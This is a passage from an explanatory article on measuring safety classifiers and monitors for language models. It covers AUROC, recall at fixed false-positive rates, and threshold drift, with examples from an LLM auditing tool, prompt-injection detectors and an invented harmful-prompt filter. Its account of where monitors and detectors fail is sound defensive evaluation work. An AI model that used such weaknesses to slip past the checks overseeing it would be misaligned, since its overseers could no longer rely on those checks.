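AUROC therefore seems adequate for discarding weak candidates, such as a probe at 0.52. It is much less reliable for choosing among good candidates that differ by a few hundredths, and Tehabsim and colleagues found three detectors on Llama 3 whose order was reversed. If the false-positive limit is known, a developer could use AUROC to discard the weak candidates and then test the rest on the larger benign set.

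### A stronger auditor and a lower AUROC

AUROC can also fall when one part of a system becomes more thorough. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing the safety of language models in languages and sectors that have no labelled test. An auditor model questions the model under test, and a judge model grades the conversations. Each run gives a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour.

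The researchers checked the tool by running it ten times on ordinary models of three sizes and ten times on copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed. AUROC here is the chance that a run on the ordinary model scores higher than a run on its altered copy. They compared a 35-billion-parameter auditor with a 122-billion-parameter one, using a 35-billion-parameter judge.

| Model under test | AUROC, 35B auditor | AUROC, 122B auditor |
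|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.970 | 0.890 |
| 9B | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| 35B | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The larger auditor's questions were harder, and the ordinary models scored lower. The altered copies already scored near the bottom of the scale, so the gap between the two groups' scores narrowed.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that AUROC should be used to measure whether the whole system separates safe models from unsafe ones, but not to choose an auditor. The first conclusion is persuasive because some judges grade more harshly than others, and AUROC doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount. The tool also has no deployed threshold, so there is no realised false-positive rate to measure.

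The researchers recommend matching the auditor's ability to that of the models under test, because an auditor that is too strong pushes every model towards failure and hides the differences the tool is meant to show. The lower AUROC reflects this loss of separation, so it is a fair criticism of the larger auditor when the purpose is to compare models. The larger auditor may well be better for finding as many failures as possible, which AUROC does not measure.

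The evidence is thin. With a 122-billion-parameter judge, the larger auditor raised AUROC for the smallest model, lowered it for the middle one and left it at 1.000 for the largest. The 95% interval around 0.890 runs from 0.71 to 1.00. Where AUROC was 1.000, the paper gives an interval of 1.000 to 1.000, because resampling two groups that don't overlap can never produce an overlap. The true AUROC could still be below 1.000. In the bell-curve model, scores with a true AUROC of 0.95 would separate ten runs from ten others perfectly about 18% of the time.

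### Three measurements on one classifier

An evaluator can usually locate a classifier's problem with three measurements: AUROC on a labelled test set, recall on the same set with the threshold reset to give the chosen false-positive rate, and the deployed threshold's false-positive rate on current traffic. Gao distinguishes three related problems: too little calibration data to set a threshold, no acceptable threshold that catches much, and calibration data that don't resemble the deployment.

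A low AUROC means the classifier ranks examples poorly overall. The developer needs better training data, a different kind of classifier or, for a probe, training on the model it will monitor.

If AUROC is high but recall at the chosen false-positive rate is low, some benign examples score as high as much of the harmful text. The developer should read the highest-scoring benign examples, correct any wrong labels, and train on more examples like the ones that really are benign. A second detector may also help, or a looser threshold followed by a further check on the flagged text.

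Probability calibration will not fix this kind of overlap. Akinrele and Gowda read recall at 1%, 5% and 10% FPR from each test set's ROC curve, so a correction such as temperature scaling, which keeps the scores in the same order, would leave those figures unchanged. This counts against their suggestion that poor calibration explains much of their detectors' low recall, and they acknowledge they didn't test calibration directly.

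If AUROC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate are both good but the deployed threshold flags far more or far fewer benign prompts than intended, the threshold is set incorrectly. The operator should reset it using benign prompts from current traffic, and use more of them if the first calibration set was small.

A misplaced threshold may explain another of Akinrele and Gowda's results. On the standard injection benchmark, RoBERTa had a higher AUROC than a simple classifier built on sentence embeddings (0.840 against 0.803) and higher recall at all three low false-positive rates. But its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts, was lower (0.643 against 0.715). They had chosen the thresholds for macro-F1 on data from the training sources, and RoBERTa's threshold probably didn't suit the new prompts.

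An invented example shows all three problems in one classifier. A developer wants to catch at least 70% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, and has a test set of 2,000 benign and 500 harmful prompts that resemble the service's traffic. Unless stated otherwise, the scores for benign and harmful prompts follow bell curves with equal spreads.

| Stage | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR, threshold reset | FPR at deployed threshold |
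|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.70 | 6% | Not deployed |
| Second version | 0.97 | 32% | Not deployed |
| Third version, at launch | 0.98 | 72% | 1.0% |
| Third version, new users | 0.98 | 72% | 3.4% |

The first version ranks prompts poorly. Even at a false-positive rate of 20%, it would catch only 46% of the harmful ones, so the developer collects more training data and starts again.

The second version has an AUROC of 0.97 but misses two-thirds of the harmful prompts at the required false-positive limit. The developer reads the 20 benign prompts above the threshold and finds that 19 are nurses' questions about overdoses. The test set contains 60 such questions, 3% of the benign prompts, and they score as high as harmful prompts. The developer adds similar questions, labelled as benign, to the training data, and the scores of the 60 test questions fall to the level of other benign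 prompts. Recall at the same limit more than doubles, although AUROC rises by only about 0.01.

The third version meets the target at launch. A few months later, a new group of users arrives, and the scores of all prompts, harmful and benign, rise by half a standard deviation. The operator notices that the classifier now flags 3.4% of traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, almost all of those flags are false alarms, so the flag rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate even without labels. Recall at the old threshold has also risen, to 86%.

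The operator labels a fresh sample and finds that AUROC and recall at 1% FPR are the same as at launch, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. Raising the threshold by half a standard deviation brings the false-positive rate back to 1% and recall back to 72%.
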